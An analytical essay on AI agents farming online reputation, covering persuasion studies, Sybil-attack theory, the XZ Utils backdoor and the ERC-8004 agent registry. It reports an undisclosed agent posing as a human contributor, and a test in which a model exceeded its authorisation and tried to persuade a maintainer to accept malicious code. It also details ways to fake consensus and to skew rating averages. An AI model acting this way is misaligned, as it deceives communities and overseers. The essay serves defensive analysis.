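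According to Frenkel and colleagues' sources, the agents began posting rapidly once they opened the accounts. A defender who expects every operation to farm as patiently as lensgarden's operator did would therefore miss some of the first agent-run campaigns. A plausible economic reason for the haste is that, if software can replace a banned account in minutes, an operator may gain more from a steady supply of new accounts than from looking after old ones. Patience makes sense when a site withholds something valuable from newcomers, such as the right to advertise or publish code.

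### The swarm argument

The *Science* article behind the "swarms" warning, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), describes what happens when many such personas work together. People judge what is normal or widely believed partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is reasonable as long as the others made up their minds independently. Newton, in *Malicious AI Swarms Could Hijack Democracy*, quotes the article's warning that "when one operator can speak through thousands of masks, that independence collapses." A swarm's agents join different communities, pick up the local manner of speaking, introduce the same story in each and then reinforce one another. A reader who sees the story in a parenting group, a football forum and a local news thread may think that many people came to believe it separately.

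This is a Sybil attack on public opinion, and it would make reputation farming more dangerous because a persona that has spent a year giving sensible advice about prams is more persuasive than a new account. Checking the personas one at a time would not help much, since each could have a consistent and largely harmless past. According to the Max Planck Society, the article therefore recommends looking for statistically unlikely agreement between accounts.

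The article is a policy argument about what agents could do, and the evidence from actual operations is less alarming so far. Meta says human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation, much as they do in legitimate businesses that adopt AI. It caught the networks in its report through behavioural signals, technical traces and links between accounts, which are hard to hide however good the writing is. Meta has an interest in showing that its defences work, but it also expects defenders' current advantage to be temporary.

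Another objection is that a swarm might fake agreement very well and still change few minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that their effect on public opinion remains in question. The swarm argument holds only if the fake consensus is convincing and the public responds to it. The better experiments test whether an AI can persuade a person it talks to, which is a slightly different question.

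### What the persuasion experiments found

The experiment that most resembles covert farming is also the most disputed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users and moderators did not know. When a comment changes a poster's mind, the poster awards the commenter a "delta". The forum shows each user's total beside their name, so a delta measures persuasion and also adds a little to the commenter's reputation.

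The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. The first responded only to the post. The second also drew on the poster's likely age, sex, politics and other traits, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. The third came from a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. In a draft paper, the team reported success rates three to six times those of human commenters. The accounts collected more than 100 deltas.

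The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that nobody had agreed to take part, that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and that the AI had invented sensitive identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers replied that people had checked each comment before it went up and that announcing the experiment would have ruined it. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

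The result is suggestive, but posters on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments and are unusually willing to admit when one works. The people in the human comparison group also chose which posts to comment on, rather than being randomly assigned to them.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran more controlled tests with consenting participants. Across four experiments they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers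 received cash prizes of up to £1,000.

AI was more persuasive than every human group. In the first experiment, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than the control conversation did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

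An unrestricted AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, similar to a debater's pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. An agent posing as an ordinary forum member would face similar limits, since people don't expect another member to write 300 words instantly. It might then argue only about as well as a champion debater, which is still formidable when one operator can run it from a hundred accounts.

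The effects also faded. Among participants the researchers reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The increase in donations was gone after about four and a half months.

Most covert accounts post messages that strangers may not read, and only occasionally get into long conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The gaps were 2.9 and 3.6 points, which implies that a single message moved opinion by about seven points. Unlike people scrolling through a feed, though, participants in such studies have agreed to read the message.

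Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

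Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and people who open a chatbot to plan a meal seldom discuss economic policy with it. A farmed persona can raise any subject, but it has some of the same difficulty because its readers can ignore it.

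Other writers have reached similar conclusions about the gap between experiments and ordinary life. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to these models, and finds no evidence of their persuasive power outside studies. This lack of evidence is a reasonable challenge to the more dramatic forecasts, but it is weaker evidence against small effects, which would be hard to notice among everything else that moves public opinion.

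None of these experiments tests how much an account's history adds to its persuasiveness. The Zurich accounts gained visible reputations during the experiment, but the researchers varied how the AI wrote its comments, not the records beside the account names. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers, and acknowledge that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. The third group in Velez and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because its participants had used a helpful chatbot before it tried to persuade them. But no group had the open conversation without the earlier use, so the results don't show whether the weeks of help made the chatbot's argument more effective.

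A direct test would show people the same message from accounts with randomly assigned histories, some new and some with a year of useful posts. It would need to measure actions as well as opinions. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Farming a record is mostly manipulation. Lensgarden's buyers sent money because they misjudged the seller, without changing their minds about anything. An experiment on policy opinions provides very little evidence about how often people make that mistake.

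### Farming with useful work

Weak effects on public opinion don't mean that software projects are safe. An influence campaign may need thousands of people to respond, but an attacker trying to get malicious code into a program may need to win over only one maintainer.

People were farming reputation on GitHub before AI agents arrived. In 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, warned of accounts that commented on or approved issues and pull requests that maintainers had closed long before. This filled the accounts' profiles with activity connected to well-known software, though anyone who followed the links could see that it did nothing for the projects.

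Kai Gritun, the agent that emailed the PouchDB maintainer Nolan Lawson, built a record with real contributions. Within two weeks of opening a GitHub account, it submitted 103 pull requests to 95 code repositories, according to Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a post for the security company Socket. Maintainers merged several into major projects, including Nx, a tool for building large programs, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes and poor style.

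The agent did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI. CSO Online reported that Lawson found out because of the email. Socket acknowledged that the projects had improved in purely technical terms.

The agent advertised paid services, which suggests its purpose was marketing, but the same record would also help someone who wanted access to those projects later. The public evidence doesn't show how much a person was involved, for example in choosing the repositories or checking the code before the agent submitted it. The failure to disclose that the account was an AI agent could have been a deliberate attempt to pass as human, or the principal may not have thought to mention it.

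The most serious known attack of this kind took much longer, and humans, not AI agents, appear to have carried it out. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches to the project in October 2021. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, had little time for it, and in 2022 several other accounts complained about slow progress and urged him to share control. Investigators later found almost no trace of those accounts anywhere else. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and published a first release in March 2023. The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let anyone with the right key run commands on affected machines over the internet.

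Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor within weeks, after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached some test versions of Linux but few of the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Kai Gritun sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, at least 87 of which received only one. Jia Tan, by contrast, worked mainly on a single project for more than two years and gained the authority to publish its releases. Having a pull request merged doesn't give a contributor that authority. Maintainers still review the contributor's next change and can reject it. Kai Gritun's two weeks of work therefore produced an impressive profile but, as far as anyone has reported, no control over any project.

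Agents could reduce the human work that the slower method requires. Jia Tan's operators had to supply more than two years of competent programming and a few impatient users to win control of one project. An agent can now do much of the programming, and other agents could play the users. An operator could also try many projects at once and continue only where a maintainer seemed ready to hand over control. There is no public case of anyone doing this with agents. Winning a maintainer's confidence might take just as long, but the operator would no longer have to spend that time working.

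A recent incident suggests that an agent may also try to win a maintainer's trust without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a summer 2026 test in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had authorised. Among other things, it tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

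## Why can a good record fail to predict good conduct?

A record of past conduct helps predict future conduct only if the person behind the account, their motives and the stakes stay much the same. Between 1999 and 2005, economists and computer scientists worked out several ways this can fail. They were thinking of people trading under pseudonyms and computers sharing files, but most of their reasoning also applies to AI agents.

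### Behaving well while the stakes are small

An account can mislead people without any false ratings if it behaves well on small matters and then cheats on a large one, as lensgarden did. Suppose one in 100 new sellers plans a fraud like lensgarden's and the rest are honest. A buyer who knows nothing else about a seller should put the risk at 1%. The seller then ships a $15 lens cap. Both an honest seller and a fraudster waiting for October would have shipped it, so the buyer should still put the risk at 1%.

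Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the buyer multiplies the odds of fraud by how much likelier a fraudster is than an honest seller to do what the seller did. A patient fraudster is as likely as an honest seller to complete these sales, so that factor is 1, and after sixty of them the risk is still 1%. The sales do rule out careless sellers and anyone who would steal $15, but they provide no evidence about whether the seller is a patient fraudster.

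A seller who cares only about money will cheat when cheating brings in more than a good reputation would earn afterwards. If the reputation is worth $500 in future profit, the seller will ship a $15 filter but take payment for a $900 camera and never send it. A good record therefore justifies trust only up to roughly the stakes the account has already faced.

A simple average understates the problem even after the fraud. Lensgarden finished with 60 honest sales and 12 fraudulent ones, so 83% of its sales were honest. But the honest sales brought in less than $1,200 and the fraudulent ones brought in $10,800, so more than 90% of the money it took in was stolen.

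In software projects, the stakes rise with a contributor's permissions rather than with the price of a sale. Jia Tan's early patches to XZ Utils, which other people reviewed, were weak evidence of how Jia Tan would use the power to publish releases.

### Starting again under a new name

Lensgarden's operator can open another shop in November. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how much cooperation a community can sustain when its members can change names freely. They found that the community has to treat newcomers badly, including honest ones, and that no more sophisticated rule does much better.

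In this model, members of a community play a repeated game. In each round, they meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the members leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

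If names were permanent, members could keep everyone cooperating by punishing anybody who had cheated in the previous round. If members can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. Members could instead threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious member or one typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established members, who may cheat them just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting over. A good record is then worth keeping, because a member who drops it has to pay dues again. In a large community where mistakes are rare, the average gain per member in each round approaches:

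1 − α/(2 − α)

Full cooperation would give 1. If a tenth of the members leave after each round, the average is about 0.95, so the dues cost the community about 5% of what it could have had. If a fifth leave, they cost about 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved, for α below 0.3, that this is the best any equilibrium can achieve in the limit of a large community and very rare mistakes. (In an equilibrium, no member can gain by changing strategy alone.)

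In the proof, established members must expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or they would cheat and return as newcomers. The most efficient way to create this gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established members, because other methods destroy value. Restricting newcomers to small transactions is therefore less efficient in the model than letting established members profit from newcomers. However, every round of the game has the same stakes, so the model leaves out the main reason a site might want such a restriction, which is to stop an account from using small good deeds to prepare for a large fraud.

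Some communities make newcomers take the first risk in a trade. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, and game-card traders who expected newcomers to send their cards first. A site could charge an entry fee instead, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have a trusted intermediary give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, which restores full cooperation in their model.

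In their model, Friedman and Resnick also assume that members don't know in advance when they will leave, and they acknowledge that people who choose their own departure date may cheat just before they go. Dues do not remove that temptation. For lensgarden's operator, who had chosen October from the start, they would have been part of the cost of preparation.

### Selling the name

A trader who wants to leave can also sell the name they trade under. The economist Steven Tadelis modelled such sales in 1999. As Friedman and Resnick summarise his model, skilled traders may sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes reputation a weaker sign of skill, though not a worthless one.

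Good records can still have some predictive value after some of the names are sold. In a hypothetical market, 100 names have excellent records, and their original owners are all competent. The owners sell 20 of the names, half of them to incompetent traders, and customers can't see the sales. A customer who chooses an excellent name still has a 90% chance of getting a competent trader, which may be much better than choosing at random. But the customer can't tell from the records which ten names to avoid.

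In a second model, which Tadelis published in 2000, traders have a reason to behave well until they leave, because they can privately sell a name with a clean record. This partly solves the problem of cheating before departure. If somebody had offered lensgarden's operator $12,000 for the account in September, selling it would have been more profitable than cheating twelve buyers out of $10,800. But the new owner would then have had to recover the $12,000, and might have committed a larger fraud to do it.

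### One owner with many names

Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority, it is practically impossible to check that each account in a large network of strangers belongs to a different person. A site might otherwise use such a check to limit these problems.

Douceur's model favors defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can block the network. Even so, participants know each other only through messages, so two accounts can directly prove that they have different owners only by doing something one owner could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in the same short period.

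Suppose a site gives every new account a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop an hour to solve. Someone with the computing power of 500 laptops can open 500 accounts in that hour. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can present ρ identities, rounded down to a whole number. If the site lets accounts solve their puzzles at different times, a single laptop can open an unlimited number of accounts by solving one puzzle after another.

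Having existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a site admits anyone q members vouch for, q dishonest members can admit as many fake accounts as they like. A smaller group can do the same if it has the resources to create enough fake members to reach q.

Even one attacker with a single laptop can get many accounts accepted if the honest members test identities at different times. With 1,000 honest members and a rule that requires ten members to vouch for each account, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 accounts.

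Stopping Sybil attacks without an authority would require that all participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone test all identities at the same moment, and that more identities vouch for each new one than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems.

Some networks implicitly rely on an authority. Douceur's examples include a storage system that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depends on the bodies that allocate them. A platform that asks new users for a phone number depends on phone companies in the same way, and the Cambridge price index suggests that an attacker can pass this check for as little as a few cents. A named authority must still ensure that each person gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for doing so.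 It notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process, and that the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities.

### Copying a whole network

Many ranking systems tolerate some fake accounts and try to calculate a score that the fakes can't distort. They usually base the score on who has vouched for whom. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of these scores can't fully resist distortion by fake accounts.

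A reputation function scores accounts using a graph in which each account is a point and each endorsement is an arrow from one point to another. The function is *symmetric* if renaming the accounts doesn't change their scores, so that each score depends only on the pattern of arrows. It is *rank-sybilproof* if nobody can match or overtake a higher-ranked account by adding fake accounts. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, except the useless one that gives every account the same score.

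Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, with Ada's score the highest and Max's among the lowest. Max registers 1,000 fake accounts, one to match each real member, and makes them endorse one another exactly as the real members do. The forum now contains two identical networks. A symmetric function scores members only by the pattern of endorsements, so it must give Ada and the fake Ada the same score. Max controls the fake Ada and therefore shares first place.

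Copying a network works against every symmetric formula, and no real member has to endorse a fake account. Copying one of 1,000 people by hand would take a long time, but software could do it quickly, and AI agents could give the copied accounts plausible things to talk about.

Attackers can do damage with far less than a full copy. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem that holds even when the attacker can add only one account. PageRank, the method behind Google's early page ranking, is symmetric. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) reports that a page can often triple or quadruple its PageRank if it and one other page agree to link only to each other.

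The theorem is less discouraging than it may sound, because its standard is very strict. Hopcroft and Sheldon argue that the standard rules out any improvement in rank through fake accounts, while a site may be content to keep the improvement small. Scores that measure trust outward from particular accounts are not symmetric, and some of them resist Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements for networks in which participants do work for one another.

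A site can also look for evidence outside the network of endorsements. *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that a genuine collaboration and a fabricated one can look identical in such a network. It proposes checking whether outsiders use what the collaborators made, but says that how to measure outside use in a trustworthy way is still an open problem. For a software library, a site might count the programs that depend on it, although an attacker could fabricate some of those too.

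Even a perfectly enforced rule of one account per person would have a limited effect on farming. It would stop Max but not lensgarden's operator, who needed only one account.

### When does farming pay?

No score or identity check prevents all of these methods, so a site may do better to ask whether farming is profitable. In the following model, which uses invented figures, an operator spends k a month to maintain each account and needs T months of good behaviour before exploiting it. The site removes a share p of the farmed accounts each month.

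The operator stops paying for an account once the site removes it. The expected upkeep for each account started is therefore k + k(1 − p) + … + k(1 − p)^(T−1), which adds up to k[1 − (1 − p)^T]/p. Only a share (1 − p)^T of the accounts survive long enough to exploit, so the survivors have to pay for the rest. Farming pays if H, the gain from one surviving account, exceeds the expected upkeep divided by the chance of survival:

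H > k[1 − (1 − p)^T] / [p(1 − p)^T]

With k = $2, T = 6 and p = 5%, about 74% of the accounts survive and the expected upkeep is $10.60, so H must exceed about $14.40. The table gives the results for other values.

| Upkeep per month | Months of preparation | Removed per month | Share surviving | Gain needed per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 6 | 5% | 74% | $14.40 |
| $0.20 | 6 | 5% | 74% | $1.44 |
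| $2.00 | 6 | 30% | 12% | $50 |
| $0.20 | 6 | 30% | 12% | $5 |
| $2.00 | 12 | 5% | 54% | $34 |
| $2.00 | 12 | 30% | 1.4% | $475 |

The gain needed to make farming worthwhile is proportional to the cost of upkeep, so if AI makes an account ten times cheaper to maintain, a tenth of the gain is enough. To restore the original $14.40 threshold through detection alone, a site would have to raise monthly removals from 5% to about 44%.

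A longer wait deters farmers much more when the site is also good at finding them. Doubling the preparation time from six months to twelve multiplies the gain needed to make farming worthwhile by about 2.4 if the site removes 5% of farmed accounts a month, and by 9.5 if it removes 30%. Each extra month gives the site another chance to catch the farmer, so a long probation mainly burdens honest newcomers if detection is weak. Entry fees also deter farmers more when detection is strong, because the farmer loses the fee on every removed account. A $5 fee adds about $6.80 to the gain needed at the 5% removal rate and $42.50 at the 30% rate.

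Real removal rates ranged from 4% to 96% over five weeks in a test by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. The accounts in that test had already done something suspicious, so the rates for dormant accounts are probably lower.

When the gain is large, neither upkeep nor detection is likely to deter the operator. Lensgarden took $10,800 after nine months. With upkeep at $2 a month, the site would have had to remove about 59% of such accounts every month to make that unprofitable, and it would probably have banned many honest sellers too. It would have been more effective to limit the gain by holding each buyer's money until the camera arrived, which would have brought H close to zero. Friedman and Resnick describe the transaction costs of such services as significant, so a site might hold payments only for expensive items or new kinds of sale.

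Upkeep is also purely a cost in the model, but lensgarden may have made a profit on its lens caps, and the operator behind Kai Gritun was advertising paid services. If the preparation pays for itself, k is zero or negative and any gain makes farming worthwhile. The operator then only has to decide whether cheating will earn more than continuing to trade honestly.

The model's expected cost is the same whether the site removes accounts one by one or all together, so it doesn't reflect the risk that a large operator will lose many accounts at once. Meta, for example, identified 575,000 dormant accounts through a shared mistake in their names. An operator who runs every account with the same software can lose the entire investment in a day.

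### What an agent's record is a record of

In the models above, one person with fairly settled abilities and motives holds a name at any given time. But an AI agent's name can stay the same while almost everything behind it changes.

An agent can keep its good record even after its model, tasks or owner change. Suppose an agent called tallybot sorts invoices for a bookkeeper for a year without a complaint. Over the next three months, the bookkeeper replaces its AI model with a newer one, lets it make bank payments, and sells the business, agent included. Tallybot keeps its name, login and excellent rating throughout. But the new model may make different mistakes, a wrong payment could cost much more than a misfiled invoice, and the new owner may have different intentions. Nobody here meant to deceive anyone, but a reputation farmer could make the same changes in order to deceive.

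According to Zhang and colleagues, older scoring methods for file-sharing networks assume relatively stable identities. These methods don't directly address an agent whose owner replaces its code. A site that rates agents therefore has to choose what each rating applies to.

| Record attached to | What it gives evidence about | Changes it can miss | How to escape a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key or account name | Past dealings under that name | A new model, tool or owner | Create a new key |
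| The model version | Typical skill and typical errors | Different instructions and purposes | Switch to another model |
| The deployed system | How this set-up handles similar tasks | A new owner or a dishonest request | Alter the set-up slightly |
| The principal | The conduct of whoever is responsible | A new model or an unfamiliar kind of task | Act through another person or company |

Attaching the record to a key is the easiest option. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review, and identifies each agent by its API key, a secret code that software uses to log in. An agent's score is α/(α + β), where α counts good outcomes, β counts bad ones, and both start at 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in Friedman and Resnick's formula.) After 60 good outcomes and no bad ones, the score is 61/62, or about 98%.

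Johnson makes old evidence fade, by about 1% a round in the simulation, so that agents can't rely on past work indefinitely. However, α and β shrink at the same rate, so an agent with a score of 98% still has that score after 100 idle rounds. Its next few outcomes will move the score more than they would have before, but until then it looks as good as an active agent. The formula also doesn't account for a change of model or owner.

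Rating the model version would let a site pool evidence from thousands of agents and quickly learn what kinds of mistakes a new version makes. The site would learn much less about why someone is using the model. The operator who ran about 100 political personas used Claude, which also serves ordinary customers. A good rating for Claude would have helped that operator, while a bad one would have penalized ordinary customers too.

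Agreement between agents is also less informative when they run on the same model because, as Johnson notes, their judgements are not independent. Suppose fifteen agents review a code change and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula for the average of correlated estimates, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], gives 15/8, so the fifteen reviews provide about as much information as two independent ones. The effect resembles a Sybil attack, even if the agents are run by fifteen honest, unconnected people.

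Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven behavioural types and measured precision, roughly the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance. Giving more weight to agents with better reputations raised precision by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under heavier adversity. Hiding each vote until all were in, which stops agents from copying one another, raised it by more than 8 points. In this simulation, keeping agents' judgements independent helped more than weighting them by reputation, though hiding votes can't remove errors that agents share because they run on the same model.

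**The deployed system** is the particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that did the work, so its record should be the best guide to how the agent will perform on similar tasks. But it is hard to decide when an altered system counts as a new one. If every update wipes the record, tallybot becomes a newcomer each time the bookkeeper installs a security fix, which gives her a reason to delay the fix. If updates inherit the old record, a farmer can build trust with one version and cheat with the next. A principal may not even need an update to cheat, because an unchanged system can do harm if someone gives it a dishonest request.

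A record attached to the principal survives updates to the agent, and the principal can be deterred. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent that a site has punished may have no record of the punishment the next time it logs in. Johnson concludes that a site has to enforce sanctions by restricting the agent's access and can't expect the agent to learn from them. A bad rating can still worry the bookkeeper, who wants to keep using the site. But her honest history is poor evidence that tallybot's new model can add correctly, and she can escape a bad record if the site fails to stop her from returning under another company's name.

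A human seller's reputation can both predict their conduct and encourage them to behave well, because the same person did the earlier work and would lose the good name. For AI agents, the prediction depends mostly on which system is deployed and the incentive depends on who the principal is, so a site needs to know both.

Zhang and colleagues propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and a lasting identity recorded on a blockchain, and keeping separate reputations for different topics. A site using this scheme could see that tallybot had new code or a new owner, and could refuse to count its invoice-sorting record towards bank payments. The site would still have to decide how much of the old record to keep after each change. It would probably need to test the new version to decide, because the old record contains no observations of it.

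## What happened when AI agents were given an open reputation registry?

The main field test of a reputation system for AI agents began on 29 January 2026, when a standard called ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company can delete its entries. The standard lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone else rate it. People from the crypto-wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the crypto exchange Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026). They wanted agents from different companies to be able to check one another without relying on a marketplace to keep the ratings. Ethereum accounts are free to create, so the registry faced the conditions in which Douceur expected Sybil attacks to succeed.

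### How the registries work

ERC-8004 has three registries, each designed as a program that runs on the blockchain. The *identity registry* gives each agent a permanent number. To find new customers for tallybot, the bookkeeper would send the registry a transaction, pay a small fee and receive a digital token with tallybot's number. The token links to a registration file, where she describes what tallybot does and lists the web addresses at which other software can reach it. She can also leave the link blank, and nobody checks whether tallybot exists or can do what she says it does.

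The agent's owner can sell its token like any other NFT, the kind of token used to trade digital art. A sale clears the agent's payment address, and the buyer has to prove control of a new one, but the ratings stay with the token. Singh warns that someone can therefore buy an old identity with a clean history. Customers are better off than in Tadelis's model of tradeable names, where sales are private, because they can see on the blockchain that the token has been transferred.

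The *reputation registry* stores ratings, each consisting of a number, up to two tags for what the number measures (such as "uptime"), and an optional link to a file with more detail, which may include proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it remains visible and marked as revoked. Any blockchain account can rate an agent, except the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorised to manage it. The registry doesn't calculate an official score. Software that requests an average has to specify whose ratings to include.

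The *validation registry* is meant for work that needs a stronger check. An agent would ask a named validator to examine a particular job, and the validator would post a result from 0 to 100. The validator might redo the job after putting down a deposit, which it would lose for reporting dishonestly, or use secure hardware that proves which program ran. This registry was not part of the official launch. Singh reports that the project withdrew it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware, and that it was still missing in September 2026.

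Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* were stricter about who could leave a rating. The first (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required reviewers to register and had each agent authorise its reviewers when it accepted a task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site dropped the registration requirement but kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live registry has neither the authorisation rule nor the score limit. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from rating an agent without its owner's agreement, but a dishonest owner could still have authorised fake reviewers. The later draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible.

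### Who registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. The data include 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
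| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

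Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum 53% had no link to a registration file, as did 37% on Base. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file but listed no service. One template describing an AI trading agent accounted for 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues describe the 3%, 4% and 15% as having a "live" service in their abstract, but they counted services declared in the file, so the share that worked may be lower.

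There is little evidence that the large stock of unused identities is being held for reputation farming, though it resembles the dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan, and a year-old identity could be worth more to a farmer. People often reserve names they never use. Of the Ethereum agents whose owners added a file after registering, 92% got it within a day, so many of the agents still without a file are probably abandoned. The study covered less than four months, which is too short to rule out an operator who is saving identities for later.

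Ownership was also concentrated, with the top 1% of wallets (blockchain accounts) holding 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. Some of this concentration is innocent, because platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. A change of owner is therefore weak evidence that somebody has bought a reputation.

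*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of Ethereum up to 9 June by OB-David, found that about 95% of some 34,000 agents had no reviewers and that agents rarely rated other agents. People who replied to the post objected that agents do most of their work off the blockchain, so the ledger may not show real cooperation. That could explain why ratings are scarce, but it doesn't make the existing ratings more reliable.

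### Why the averages were unreliable

Xiong and colleagues found that the registry met none of their four conditions for trusting an average rating. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and faking the average must cost more than the faked average is worth.

The registry's ratings had no common scale because reviewers could enter almost any number under any tag. On Base, 732 ratings tagged "revenues" averaged about 1,640, apparently in dollars, while all 2,946 tagged "trade" were zero. Averaging an agent's revenue with its uptime is meaningless. Software can select ratings by tag, but that helps only if reviewers use each tag consistently. On Ethereum, the tag "review" covered some scores out of 5 and others out of 100. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* recommends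 recording one to five stars as 20 to 100, which would solve the problem for star ratings if everyone did it, but the registry doesn't enforce this.

A single reviewer can also move a plain average as far as they like. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating moves the average to a target t if its value is:

(n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero, and the registry accepts far larger numbers. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but not a slower one that raises an agent's average with fake perfect ratings. An agent with n ratings averaging m needs n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect ratings, rounded up, to reach an average of t. If tallybot had ten ratings averaging 85, five fake ratings of 100 would bring it to 90. Among agents rated on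 a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one perfect rating to pass 90, and between 68% and 88%, depending on the blockchain, needed no more than five.

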